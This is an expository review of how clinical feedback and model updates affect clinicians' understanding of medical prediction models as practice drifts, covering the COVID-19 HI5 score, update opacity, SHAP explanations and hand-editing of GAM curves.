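# Using clinical feedback to keep medical AI understandable as practice changes

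## What comprehensibility, clinical feedback and updating mean

Medical AI is software that estimates risks, reads images or drafts clinical text from patient data, and clinicians use its output when they decide on care. Its core is a model, a set of numerical rules that a computer has fitted to past cases. Patients, treatments and record-keeping continue to change after the fitting stops. Developers can update the model in response, but clinicians then have to learn the updated model. The open question is whether information from everyday care can guide these updates so that clinicians can still understand the system and compare its output with their own judgement.

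### A score that doctors could follow

*A hyperinflammation clinical risk tool, HI5-NEWS2, stratifies hospitalised COVID-19 patients* (Ardern-Jones, Phan and colleagues, 2023) describes HI5, a risk score built at a hospital trust in Southampton, England, using data from 539 patients from early 2020. HI5 adds up points for five routine blood tests that mark an excessive inflammatory response. C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation, can contribute up to 12 of the 44 points, and the platelet count up to 4. A patient with a C-reactive protein of 160 mg/L would get 9 points for it. If the other four tests added 15, the total of 24 would be 55% of the maximum, well above the 28% at which HI5 counts as high. The team combined HI5 with NEWS2, a standard score of bedside observations such as breathing rate and oxygen level, and called patients high-risk if they scored high on both.

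A doctor could follow the reasoning, because severe inflammation seemed to be killing many of these patients. Among those who received no dexamethasone, a steroid that suppresses inflammation, 36.0% of the high-risk group died within 28 days, compared with 7.8% of the low-risk group.

On 16 June 2020 the investigators of RECOVERY, a large British randomised trial, announced that dexamethasone saved lives. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* reports that the drug cut deaths by about a third in patients on ventilators and by about a fifth in patients on oxygen, but did not reduce deaths in those who needed no oxygen. Southampton changed its treatment guidelines immediately. Among patients who received the drug early, 18.0% of the high-risk group and 9.2% of the low-risk group died (the small rise in the low-risk group could have been due to chance). The death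 rate in patients whose blood and bedside results put them at high risk had been nearly five times that of the low-risk group, and was now about twice as high. "High inflammation, therefore high risk" still correctly described how the score was calculated, but it had become a much poorer guide to a patient's actual risk.

The comparison is observational, and most of the treated patients came from the second wave of the pandemic, so other changes in care may have contributed. Ardern-Jones and colleagues also did not report that the score was used to guide treatment. Clinicians did use the survival calculator of Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) report that 28-day survival rose from 77.0% among Northwell's early COVID-19 patients to 89.1% among later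 ones. The calculator's ability to rank patients barely changed, with the chance that it placed a random survivor above a random patient who died going from 0.772 to 0.758. But the average gap between predicted and observed survival grew from about 5 percentage points to about 12.

A new treatment does not always worsen a model's performance. *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19* reports that the British 4C scores performed about as well in 76,588 second-wave patients as in first-wave patients, even though steroids had become routine.

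### Accuracy, comprehensibility and agreement

Accuracy, comprehensibility and agreement with clinical judgement are separate properties, and a system can have any one of them without the other two. Accuracy is how well a system's outputs match what happens to patients. Comprehensibility is how well a clinician can say why the system gave an output and predict when it will be right or wrong. Agreement with clinical judgement is how far the system's outputs and reasons match what experienced clinicians would conclude. The Southampton score, for example, stayed easy to read while it became less accurate about patients' prospects.

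A medical AI can be accurate without being comprehensible. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a specialist who settles on one treatment while a neural network recommends another, and who cannot ask it for its reasons. If the network is right, it is accurate even though the specialist neither understands it nor agrees with it.

EuroSCORE, an equation for predicting death after heart surgery, was comprehensible but little else. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports its performance across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. By 2011, the equation predicted an average mortality of 7.6%, but 2.8% of patients died. A surgeon who knew the equation and its history could explain why a patient scored high, but could also foresee that the figure would be too high and so would have disagreed with it.

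Agreement alone is the easiest to mistake for success. If an opaque network were trained on past reports from a department where every radiologist overlooks the same faint sign of disease, it would repeat the oversight and the radiologists would approve its output.

### Testing whether clinicians understand

A system is *simulatable* to the degree that people can predict its outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) separates two tests of this. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input with its output and explanation, and predicts what would happen if the input changed. For the Southampton patient, a counterfactual question would be whether HI5 would still be high if the C-reactive protein were 40 instead of 160. (It would: the patient loses 9 points, and the remaining 15 are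 34% of the maximum.)

*Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) gives a clear procedure for a forward test, using software that flags unusual reviews. Participants studied 20 reviews with the model's outputs but no explanations, then predicted the outputs for ten new reviews. They then predicted the same ten again with access to explanations, so any gain had to come from the explanations. The researchers repeatedly warned participants to predict the model's output rather than give their own opinion of the reviews. That warning would matter even more with doctors, because if they answered from clinical judgement, the test would measure how often they agree with the model instead of how well they can predict it.

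The participants did well from the start, and the explanations did not help. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), people could edit a text and watch the model's output and explanation change, yet they predicted new outputs only slightly better than by guessing. Explanations did not help them predict even linear models, which add up weighted inputs and which researchers tend to consider inherently readable. Neither experiment involved clinical decisions, but they are still a good reason not to assume that a doctor who has seen an explanation can predict the model's output.

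Asking clinicians to spot the system's errors comes closer to testing the skill they need on a ward. However, if a model is right in 90% of cases, a doctor who always trusts it will judge its outputs correctly 90% of the time and catch none of its mistakes. Researchers therefore have to report separately how often clinicians recognise wrong outputs and how often they reject correct ones.

The easiest way to measure comprehensibility is to ask users to rate it. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had users rate on a seven-point scale whether an explanation showed them why the system gave its output, alongside simulation tests. Ratings are the weakest evidence of comprehensibility because there is no correct answer to check them against, so users can give a seven to a fluent explanation that misdescribes the model. Ratings also risk mixing understanding with approval, and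 Hase and Bansal had to tell users to disregard whether the prediction was correct. A low rating is still useful to whoever designs the screen.

### What clinicians can feed back, and what it can change

Clinical feedback is any information from care that someone can use to change the system. It can lead to changes in several parts. *Weights* are the numbers that set how much each input counts. *Permitted relationships* are limits developers place on the model, such as a rule that predicted risk may never fall as C-reactive protein rises. *Concepts* are intermediate findings with clinical names, such as fluid in the lung, which some models estimate first and then combine into a diagnosis. The *threshold* is the predicted risk at which the system issues an alert, and the *explanation display* is what the clinician sees beside the output.

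| Signal | Example | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A radiologist relabels a scan that the software marked normal | Weights, through retraining; concepts, if the correction concerns a named finding |
| Rating | A nurse gives an explanation two out of seven | Explanation display; weights, where developers train a language model on ratings |
| Override | A doctor dismisses a sepsis alert | Threshold; weights, once someone has established who was right |
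| Edit | A doctor rewrites part of a drafted discharge letter | Weights of the language model; wording of the display |
| Stated rule | A panel decides that risk must not fall as kidney function worsens | Permitted relationships |
| Outcome | A patient is alive or dead at 28 days | Weights, overall level of risk, threshold |

These signals serve different goals. Corrections, overrides and edits record what clinicians thought, so training on them almost automatically raises the model's agreement with clinicians, and it also passes on any mistakes they share. Outcomes are evidence about accuracy, but they arrive late and depend on the treatment the patient received, which the model's output may have influenced (a feedback loop). A stated rule probably improves comprehensibility most, because it gives the doctor one fact about the model that holds for every patient.

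The form of the feedback also matters. In *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) point out that free-text radiology reports vary widely in length and style, and that a model retrained on them learns those differences. They want radiologists to fill in fixed templates instead. They also mention *explanatory interactive learning*, in which users give feedback on the model's explanation as well as its answer.

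### Kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in patients, data or practice that makes what the model learned less accurate. An expert group convened by the British medicines and devices regulator classifies drift by what has changed. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) uses *X* for the inputs and *y* for the outcome that the model predicts.

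*Covariate drift* is a change in P(*X*), the spread of the inputs. After a software update to mammography machines slightly altered the images, an unchanged AI system recalled three times as many women for further tests. *Target drift* is a change in P(*y*), how common the outcome is, as when the pandemic raised rates of pneumonia. *Concept drift* is a change in P(*y*|*X*), the outcome to expect from given inputs. For example, when the blood-sugar criterion for diabetes is revised, the same patient with the same results now has a different diagnosis. The group also classifies a deliberate change of threshold as concept drift, but "update" is a clearer term because a manufacturer chooses to make that change.

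Dexamethasone caused both concept drift, because the same blood results came to mean a lower chance of death, and target drift, because fewer patients died overall. Rotalinti and colleagues note that causes often overlap in this way and that nobody can yet reliably tell how much each one contributes to a model's decline. Drift can take days or weeks after a new guideline, or five or ten years when the population changes.

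The effect of drift on comprehensibility depends on its type. If patients only become older, the model gives more high scores, but a doctor's explanation of those scores stays true. Concept drift can make the explanation itself false, though it is less clear how often this happens. In *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026) examined 25,344 admissions to Polish intensive care units between 2010 and 2020. The association with death changed over the decade for 22 of 48 patient characteristics, but only 6 of those changes remained after adjustment for which hospitals contributed data and for the changing mix of patients. A fixed model came to predict too many deaths, but the relative weight of its factors still held. This suggests that drift tends to make a model's predicted risks inaccurate before it makes the explanation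 for them wrong. The Southampton score was more vulnerable because the new drug acted on what the score measured.

### How often systems change

An update is any change to a deployed system that can alter its outputs or their meaning, including a new threshold or a new display. Hatherley distinguishes three updating schemes, which he takes from *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021).

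| Scheme | Gathering new data | Watching performance | Releasing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | As need or opportunity arises | User complaints and occasional audits | Infrequently |
| Dynamic | As need or opportunity arises | Continuously | Regularly, as separate releases |
| Continuous | All the time, as part of routine care | Continuously | Regularly, with monitoring results and new data feeding straight into the model |

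EuroSCORE was updated conventionally, with its successor appearing some 13 years after the original. QRISK, a British score for heart attack and stroke, is revised every year, which puts it between conventional and dynamic updating. The terms vary between papers. Jenkins and colleagues use "complete dynamic system" for what Hatherley calls continuous updating, while *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (Tanner, Keogh and colleagues, 2023) uses "dynamic" for any repeated updating.

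Between releases, a conventional or dynamic system is a *locked model*, whose parameters stay fixed until someone issues a new version. This gives clinicians a stable system to learn. Jenkins and colleagues warn that in a continuous system, a patient's predicted risk may change because the model has changed, even if the patient's condition has not. Hatherley uses the term *update opacity* for cases where expert users cannot explain why the new version's output differs.

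### Post-hoc explanations and SHAP values

HI5 needs no separate explanation, because its points are the calculation. Most neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees are harder to read, so developers add a post-hoc explanation, an approximate account of how the model works that a separate method produces afterwards. For images, this is often a saliency map, which highlights the regions that most affected the output. González and colleagues call saliency maps the most popular explanation technique for deep learning and note that some researchers doubt their usefulness.

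SHAP values are a common way to explain models that work from patient records. They divide one prediction among the input features, using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a payoff fairly among players. Suppose a model uses only C-reactive protein and oxygen level, and gives a patient a 30% risk of death, while its average output across a comparison group is 10%. Holding this patient's C-reactive protein fixed and averaging over other people's oxygen levels gives 18%. Holding only the oxygen level fixed gives 16%.

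Adding C-reactive protein first raises the risk by 8 points (10 to 18), and adding it after oxygen raises it by 14 (16 to 30). Its SHAP value is the mean of the two, 11 points. Oxygen contributes 6 or 12 points depending on the order, so its value is 9. The starting risk plus the two SHAP values equals the final risk (10 + 11 + 9 = 30). With dozens of inputs there are too many orders to try, so software usually has to estimate the values or take mathematical shortcuts.

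The bars a doctor sees on the screen describe the model. If a new drug halves the danger of inflammation and the model stays locked, C-reactive protein will still show +11 for this patient. The values also depend on the comparison group. If a new group has an average output of 14%, the two bars must add up to 16 points instead of 20, although neither the patient nor the model has changed. A hospital that refreshes its comparison data has therefore made an update in the sense used above, even if nobody retrained the model.

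### The full loop

To keep a system understandable, its makers and users would have to repeatedly collect feedback, update the system, check that clinicians understand the new version, and release it. Levy and colleagues worked out in detail how to maintain accuracy through such a cycle. Their program examines the latest 2,000 patients each time 500 more arrive, and it updates the model when the average error exceeds 3 percentage points. It can count each patient's outcome only after 28 days. They also propose notifying clinicians of performance and updates, but a notice doesn't test whether clinicians can predict how the new version will behave.

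The missing check might work like this for the Southampton score. By autumn 2020, high-risk patients on dexamethasone are dying far less often than earlier high-risk patients did. The developers add treatment as an input. Before release, they give ward doctors a set of cases, some treated and some not, and ask them to predict which risk group the new version will assign and where it is likely to be wrong. If the doctors do worse than they did with the old version, the developers change the display, the training or the model itself, and test again.

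This check takes clinicians' time, and the wards keep using the outdated score until it is finished. There is therefore a case for skipping it when drift is fast and the update is small, such as a uniform lowering of every predicted risk. In the United States, a predetermined change control plan lets a maker agree in advance with the regulator which updates it may release and how it will test each one, and those tests could in principle include a test of understanding. The check would also have to be repeatable. Ardern-Jones and colleagues were already proposing trials of stronger anti-inflammatory drugs such as tocilizumab for their high-risk group, and a successful trial would have changed the meaning of the score again.

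## The argument that updates themselves make a model harder to understand

An update can restore a model's accuracy and still leave doctors less able to judge its output. Joshua Hatherley, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, argued this in the 2025 paper that introduced the term "update opacity".

### From repeated use to an outdated picture

Doctors learn when to follow a model by using it repeatedly, and seldom look inside it. They may notice, for example, that it reports pneumonia too readily in patients with old lung scars. Hatherley calls this understanding of the system a mental model, and it is based on the one version they have used.

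Hatherley cites research showing that additional training data can lower a model's overall accuracy, and that training on the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. An update meant to fix one problem, such as poor performance on images from a new scanner, may therefore change the answers for patients whom the problem never affected. What a doctor has learned about how the model handles lung scars may stop being true, with nothing on the screen to show it. The newer version may also be worse for a particular patient, so a doctor who notices a changed answer has to decide which answer to trust.

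The last step of the argument concerns explanations. In the earlier SHAP example, a patient's 30% risk of death was made up of a 10% average, 11 points for C-reactive protein and 9 for oxygen. After an update, the model gives the same patient a 22% risk because C-reactive protein now adds only 3 points. The new bars account fully for the 22%, but a doctor who sees only them cannot tell why the model would have given 30% a month earlier.

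Comparing post-hoc explanations from two versions of a model can reduce update opacity, although Hatherley concludes that such explanations cannot, because each one describes a single version. If the hospital kept the old version and ran both, the two sets of bars would show that the whole drop of 8 points came from C-reactive protein. They would not show why the model now gives the test less weight. Doctors might have started to use a better treatment for inflammation, or a new laboratory system might be recording the test wrongly. Only the better treatment would be a reason to trust the lower figure.

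### What update opacity is

In Hatherley's definition, update opacity occurs when the previous and current versions of a model give different outputs for the same input, and human experts who inspect the system cannot say why, in general, the outputs differ.

Hatherley contrasts update opacity with two kinds of opacity that the philosopher Anders Søgaard described. *Training opacity* means experts cannot say how the training data led to the model's parameters. *Inference opacity* means they cannot say why the model gives *y* for *x*. Hatherley treats update opacity as a subtype of inference opacity that involves two versions of the model instead of one. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction between learning and prediction, and notes that even designers with full access to the learning process may not understand it. A doctor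 with the complete training records would therefore not know, from those alone, why an answer had changed.

The definition covers only cases where the output changes. *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* (Artelt, Hinder and colleagues, 2021) points out that two versions can also give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose a new version largely ignores C-reactive protein and relies on which ward ordered the blood test. Its outputs might match the old ones for months, but it would fail in different cases from the ones a doctor had learned to expect.

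### Variation over time and between hospitals

Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, distinguish two ways a system can be inconsistent. *Diachronic evolution* is change in one system over time, and *synchronic variation* is difference between copies of a system in use at the same time in different places.

Hatherley illustrates both with two patients who are alike in every relevant respect. A doctor enters the first patient's details, and the system returns a diagnosis, which she accepts. The system is then updated, and when she enters the same details for the second patient, it returns a different diagnosis. In the other version, the doctor sees the second patient at another hospital that uses the same product. Each hospital has updated its copy on its own records, so the second patient again gets a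 different diagnosis.

The doctor may see the two patients months apart and never notice the conflict. She would then unknowingly rely on an outdated understanding of the system, which is arguably more dangerous than being puzzled by the conflict.

Copies of a model vary between hospitals only when they are updated separately, on different data or on the same data in a different order. Developers can sometimes prevent this through federated learning, in which hospitals jointly train one shared model while keeping their patient records on site. According to Hatherley and Sparrow, this requires new computing infrastructure and common data formats, and a model that suits all sites moderately well may serve the patients of one site worse than a local model would. But separate updates create more versions to monitor, 20 a year if five hospitals each update their own copy four times.

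### Doctors and guidelines change too

One objection is that this argument holds software to a stricter standard than people. A consultant may give different advice in June than she did in March, and her colleagues may never learn why. Committees often revise guidelines for diabetes or cancer, and many doctors follow the revisions without knowing the reasons for them.

Hatherley accepts that unexplained change causes trouble wherever it occurs. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, advice on protective equipment changed often and without clear reasons, and doctors became confused and distrustful. He still thinks software deserves more concern. A colleague can answer questions about why her advice changed. Human expertise is also more stable than a model, whose answers can change drastically after a small update. People also tend to follow automated advice without checking it (*automation bias*),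 and one model can affect millions of decisions.

These replies work better against the comparison with colleagues than against the comparison with guidelines. A ward doctor cannot question a guideline committee either, although she can usually look up the evidence it used. A national guideline also affects many patients, so scale does not distinguish a model from a guideline. Whether the claim about stability holds depends on the update, since one that lowers every predicted risk uniformly is easy to follow.

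Hatherley and Sparrow had already conceded in 2022 that clinicians cope with tools that change and with devices that differ between hospitals, and that continuing medical education exists partly for this reason. They replied that an adaptive system might change faster than clinicians can adapt. This is plausible for a system that learns continuously, but it hardly applies to EuroSCORE, whose users had some 13 years to get used to the first version. The objection therefore answers Hatherley's worry about rare, well-announced updates, but not about frequent or silent ones.

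### Whether proven reliability is enough

A second objection comes from *computational reliabilism*, a theory by the philosopher Juan Durán and colleagues. Under this theory, a person is justified in believing a computed result if a reliable process produced it. Evidence of reliability includes sound technical design, the use of accepted science, and a fit with the goals of the communities that use the results. A doctor who knows that the new version has passed rigorous tests would then not need to know why it differs from the old one.

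Hatherley replies that it is often unclear whether the doctor or the system is more reliable. The answer can depend on whether they are compared across the whole population, the local community or patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison. He adds that patients depend on the decisions that doctors and software reach together, so testing the software alone cannot settle the question.

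An update can pass its tests and still mislead a doctor. In a made-up example, the old version is right about 900 of 1,000 patients and the new one about 920, so overall accuracy rises by 2 percentage points. The new version corrects 50 of the old errors but makes 30 new ones. If those 30 errors mostly involve the kind of patient for whom the doctor had learned to trust the system, she will now accept mistakes that the accuracy figure does not show.

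The objection still holds where a system is clearly better than doctors across all the relevant groups and doctors simply defer to it, because they then do not need a mental model that an update could spoil. Hatherley and Sparrow accept that a system's superior accuracy can justify a clinician in relying on it, and that she can tell the patient so. But accuracy does not make an updated system understandable. The clinician may still struggle to explain which factors led to the recommendation or what would have changed it, and a patient who wants to share in the decision needs that information.

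### Explanations that compare two versions

A *bi-factual explanation* addresses the missing comparison most directly of the remedies Hatherley considers. It explains why two actual outcomes differ, such as why the current version gave one patient diagnosis *y* when an earlier version gave a similar patient diagnosis *z*. A counterfactual explanation instead compares an actual outcome with one that did not happen, as in "With an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000, you would have got the loan." Hatherley takes the distinction from Tim Miller, whose *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) already uses an updated model as an example of a question about two actual situations.

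Hatherley writes that such explanations have received little attention, but computer scientists had already developed some of the methods needed. Artelt and colleagues take a case that both versions classify correctly and compute, for each version, a small change to the inputs that would alter its answer. The difference between the two changes indicates how the reasons for the versions' answers differ. In one test, they trained a model of house prices on areas with low levels of nitrogen oxides, a form of air pollution, and then retrained it on all areas. The comparison correctly identified the pollution variable and almost nothing else. They also propose a way to carry an explanation over to the next version. If a reviewer agrees that a certain change to a case should reverse the output, developers can add the changed case to the training data with the reversed answer, which makes the new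 model more likely to respond to that change in the same way.

*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) describes the disagreements as a list of rules. Its program, DeltaXplainer, runs both versions on the training cases and marks each case as "agree" or "disagree". It then fits a decision tree to these marks and turns every branch that leads to "disagree" into a rule. For example, one rule might be that the versions differ for loan applicants with a salary above a certain amount and an education level within a certain range.

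Its success depended on the kind of change. In a test with electricity-market data, the team simulated an abrupt shift, and an average of 7.5 rules captured 82% of the disagreements. When they simulated slight noise instead, two rules captured only 25%. Removing the limit on the number of rules raised this to 39%, but produced a list of about 61 rules, which few people would read. Clinical updates that respond to gradual drift may resemble the noise more than the shift. If so, a short list of rules would miss most of what had changed. Rida and colleagues left tests with human readers to future work.

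Such tests matter because the choice of examples can determine whether a comparison helps. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied lay participants using a simple grid game. Participants correctly judged 72.7% of harmful updates when the demonstration highlighted the contrast between versions, but 42.0% when it replayed the situation they had given feedback on.

Hatherley himself cautions that a bi-factual explanation would still be post-hoc. It would approximate the change in the model's reasoning, and a plausible but wrong account could make doctors overconfident. He cites a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring pictures even for untrained networks. A second explanation also gives busy doctors more to read. Hatherley does not reject post-hoc methods altogether, and he co-authored *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025).

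### Update cards and compatible updates

Developers sometimes publish a *model card*, a short document about how well a model performs in different groups of people. Hatherley suggests an *update card* for each new version, which would list changes in performance, the make-up of the training data, and known limitations and biases. It could also report whether the system has become more or less cautious about diagnosing a condition.

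He sees two main limits. Developers could hardly maintain the cards for a system that changes every other day. And a card describes the version as a whole, while the doctor wants to know about her patient. If she reads that sensitivity rose from 84% to 87%, she still does not know why this patient's result went from positive to negative. But the card might help her predict errors, which is half of what comprehensibility requires. If she learns from it that the new version misses more fractures in children, she can check children's scans more carefully, even without knowing why it misses them.

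The third remedy is to constrain the update. Developers can aim for high compatibility, meaning that the new version stays right in most of the cases the old one got right. Doctors then see fewer unexpected changes, but the ones that remain are still unexplained. Hatherley notes that higher compatibility tends to reduce the gain in accuracy that motivated the update. Compatibility is also hard to measure when nobody can establish the right answer, as with sepsis, which has no universally accepted definition or test.

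### Whether interpretable models escape the problem

Hatherley finds each remedy incomplete and suggests that, until better ones exist, hospitals may often do best to prefer interpretable models, which are simple enough for users to follow from input to output. He thinks such models could eliminate update opacity. Critics object that simpler models are less accurate. Hatherley responds that they often perform as well as opaque ones, and that a slightly less accurate model may lead to better decisions if doctors understand it. He treats this as an empirical question.

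The Southampton score illustrates how an interpretable model could make updates easier to follow. If a revised HI5 gave C-reactive protein at most 6 points instead of 12, a doctor could work out exactly why any patient's total had changed, but only if she had both the old and new tables. Even then, she could not learn from them why the developers' data now supported 6 points.

Even in a readable model, the reasons behind the output could still change with each update. Blood tests for inflammation tend to rise and fall together, so a refitted score could move points from one test to another with hardly any change in accuracy. The doctor would see the move and might mistake it for a medical discovery. An interpretable model therefore makes it much easier to see what changed, but helps less in judging whether the change was good. Hatherley also acknowledges that decision trees can grow too large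 to follow.

### Making relevant changes accessible

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) revise the idea in *Update Opacity*. They now define update opacity as a failure to make relevant changes accessible to a particular user, in a form she can use in her role and in the time she has. They no longer locate the problem simply in what experts can work out from the model. To "say why" an output changed, the user must understand enough to identify the main basis of the difference, communicate it and act appropriately, but she does not need a full causal account.

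Users can lack access to the information because nobody recorded it, because they cannot reach it in time, or because they find it too technical or too detailed. The same update may therefore be opaque to a doctor on a night shift and clear to an auditor. Ferrario and Hatherley also include changes to thresholds, data processing and screens, which the 2025 definition left out because it focused on model versions.

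Since nobody could absorb a notice about every change, they propose a rule for selecting the important ones. The provider first draws up a *trustworthiness profile*, which lists the properties the system must have and how to measure each one. The measurements at time *t* form a list of numbers, **m**(*t*), and a function assigns each such list to one of a few *trustworthiness levels*. In their simplest example, the profile contains only accuracy, and boundaries at 0.68 and 0.9 separate three levels. An update that moves the system across a boundary calls for escalation, such as a return to the old version or a new assessment under the EU AI Act.

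Updates that stay within a level can still disrupt what users have learned. For these, the provider calculates the distance Δ between the measurements at deployment, **m**(*t*₀), and those after the update, **m**(*tᵢ*), and informs users if it exceeds a threshold ε that depends on the setting. One simple choice for Δ is the sum of the absolute differences between the measurements.

### A worked case: stroke triage

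Their medical example is a system that uses brain scans and clinical data to recommend whether patients with a suspected stroke should be treated on site, transferred to a specialist centre, or monitored. The system has been in use for eight months at the highest trustworthiness level when new software on the hospitals' CT scanners alters the images. The provider retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its decision threshold. Overall performance improves slightly, and the system's trustworthiness level stays the same. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores, and many borderline recommendations change.

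Ferrario and Hatherley give no measurements for this system. The measurements below are invented to show how the rule would work, assuming a threshold ε of 0.10.

| Measure | At deployment | After the update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to rank patients by risk (1 is perfect) | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| False-positive rate | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Share of patients over 75 with a transfer recommendation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

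The differences add up to 0.14, so the provider has to inform users. A banner in the triage software would warn doctors that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. One tap would open a summary of which recommendations changed, for whom and in which direction. Auditors would get a full technical record.

Without the last row of the table, the sum would be 0.02 and doctors would not be notified. The rule can detect only changes that someone thought to measure, and the changes that surprise doctors may well be those that nobody anticipated. Another weakness is that the rule always measures change from the system as first deployed. If doctors spend a year getting used to new behaviour and a later update returns the system to roughly its original state, the measured change is close to zero. The rule then requires no notice, even though the doctors' expectations are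 wrong again. Measuring from the version that users last learned would avoid this.

Ferrario and Hatherley also discuss responsibility. Four days after the update, a junior doctor who has not heard about it leaves a patient under observation who should have been transferred, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that this doctor knew about the change. A banner that doctors must acknowledge would create a record, but a tap during an emergency is weak evidence that the doctor understood the message.

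### Which claims need experiments

Parts of the argument follow from the definitions and need no data. An explanation of one version of a model contains no information about another version, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't show which patients get different answers after an update. A doctor could also understand why the current version gives its output without knowing why the previous version's output was different.

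Retraining experiments can test how much update opacity matters in hospitals. They can show how many patients get a different answer from the model after a realistic update, and whether those patients have anything in common that a doctor could learn to recognize. If few answers change, or if the changes are confined to an obvious group of patients, update opacity is a minor problem.

Updates can also spoil doctors' mental models only if those models were good to begin with. People made poor predictions in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, which gives some reason to doubt this, though clinicians who use one system daily for months may do much better. An experiment would have to test clinicians on the old version, then on the new one, and follow them long enough to see how quickly they recover. It would also need a group that receives no notice of the update because, if Hatherley's worry about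 overload is right, a notice could do more harm than silence. Ferrario and Hatherley call for tests of how different notices affect doctors' reliance on a system.

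## Development studies that build clinicians' judgement into a model

Developers can ask for clinicians' judgement when building a model and each time they rebuild it. Clinicians can redraw part of the model by hand, state whether a factor should raise or lower the risk, correct the named findings behind a diagnosis, or show through their choices and edits which outputs they prefer. Any of these methods could keep a changing model close to clinical reasoning. But each builds in a judgement made at a particular time, and a new treatment can make that judgement wrong.

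### When a clinician should overrule the data

The best-known example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, suggest that the records did show this pattern, probably because patients with asthma received earlier and more intensive care, so fewer of them died.

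Suppose that 6% of patients with asthma die under intensive care, compared with 10% of other patients, and that 15% of the patients with asthma would die without it. A model fitted to the records will give the asthma group a 6% risk, which is correct for patients who receive intensive care. But if a hospital uses the model to decide whom to admit, it will send some of these patients home, where their risk is 15%. If a clinician removes the pattern, the model will fit the old records slightly less well, but the admission decisions will be safer.

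Testing the edited model on old records cannot show whether the clinician was right, because the patients in those records had the extra care. She has to know why they did well. The right edit also depends on the model's purpose. A hospital that only wants to forecast deaths among patients receiving their usual care should keep the pattern.

### Editing a model's curves by hand

The asthma effect was easy to find and remove because the pneumonia model is a *generalised additive model* (GAM). A GAM gives each feature its own score and adds the scores up:

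*g*(*y*) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

Each *x* is a feature, such as age, and each *f* is a curve that converts the feature's value into a score. β₀ is the starting value. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the total *g*(*y*) is the logarithm of the odds. Because the scores are added together, an editor can redraw one curve without changing the others. HI5, the Southampton score, has much the same structure, with a few whole-number steps in place of curves.

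Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a program for editing a model's curves without writing code. The user selects part of a curve and can level it, replace it with a straight line, delete its effect or force it to rise. To force a rise, the program finds the rising curve closest to the original, giving more weight to values that many patients have. The screen shows how each edit changes accuracy, both overall and among the patients it affects.

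The team used the program on the pneumonia model, trained on data from 14,199 patients. They deleted the effect of asthma, so the condition neither raised nor lowered the predicted risk. They considered this a cautious edit, since asthma might well raise the risk. They also found that predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. The physician on the team feared that very old people would miss out on care, so the team levelled the curve. This lowered accuracy by 0.0004 and caused new false alarms for two of the 28 affected patients in the checking sample. The program also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, who live longer on average.

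A second model, trained on 26,564 children at a large hospital, predicted which of them would be treated for sepsis. Its risk curve for temperature dipped slightly between 103 and 104°F (about 39.4 to 40°C). The physician suspected that doctors had waited to see whether fever medicine worked and had therefore started sepsis treatment too late for it to be counted in the model. The physician levelled the dip but kept a flat stretch in the curve for breathing rate, because children with asthma or bronchiolitis breathe fast without having sepsis.

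Some edits reflect which kind of error the clinician considers worse. The physician raised the predicted risk for extremely low blood pressure, even though the lowest readings were probably measurement errors, because a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case of sepsis. Wang and colleagues note that they might edit a prostate cancer model in the opposite direction, since false alarms do more harm there.

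Editors can also disagree about the same curve. Wang and colleagues gave a loan-default model to seven data scientists, none recruited as a clinician. Five thought one rising section of a curve made sense. Two of those five flattened it anyway, one kept it, and another would not change it without asking a finance expert. All seven gave the editing program the top rating for enjoyment, but the study did not test whether editing helped anyone predict the model's outputs.

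GAM Changer saves every edit with its date and a note of the reason, and lets users undo them. If patients with asthma later stopped receiving special treatment, a reviewer who thought to look could find the old edit and reconsider it. The edits apply only to the finished model, so retraining on new records could bring the asthma pattern back unless the developers repeated the edit. A doctor who saw only the total risk would probably not notice that the pattern had returned.

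### Fixing the direction of an effect

A *monotonic constraint* preserves clinicians' judgement when a model is retrained. It fixes the direction in which the model's output may move when one input rises and the others stay the same. Developers get this direction from clinicians and enter it as a setting before training.

Suppose a model predicts survival after prostate cancer treatment, and clinicians expect survival to fall as prostate-specific antigen (PSA) rises. PSA is a blood protein that is often raised in men with this cancer. While the program builds a decision tree, it rejects any split that would give men with higher PSA better predicted survival than otherwise similar men with lower PSA. It also limits later splits so they cannot reverse this order. The data still determine the size of the effect, which can be zero.

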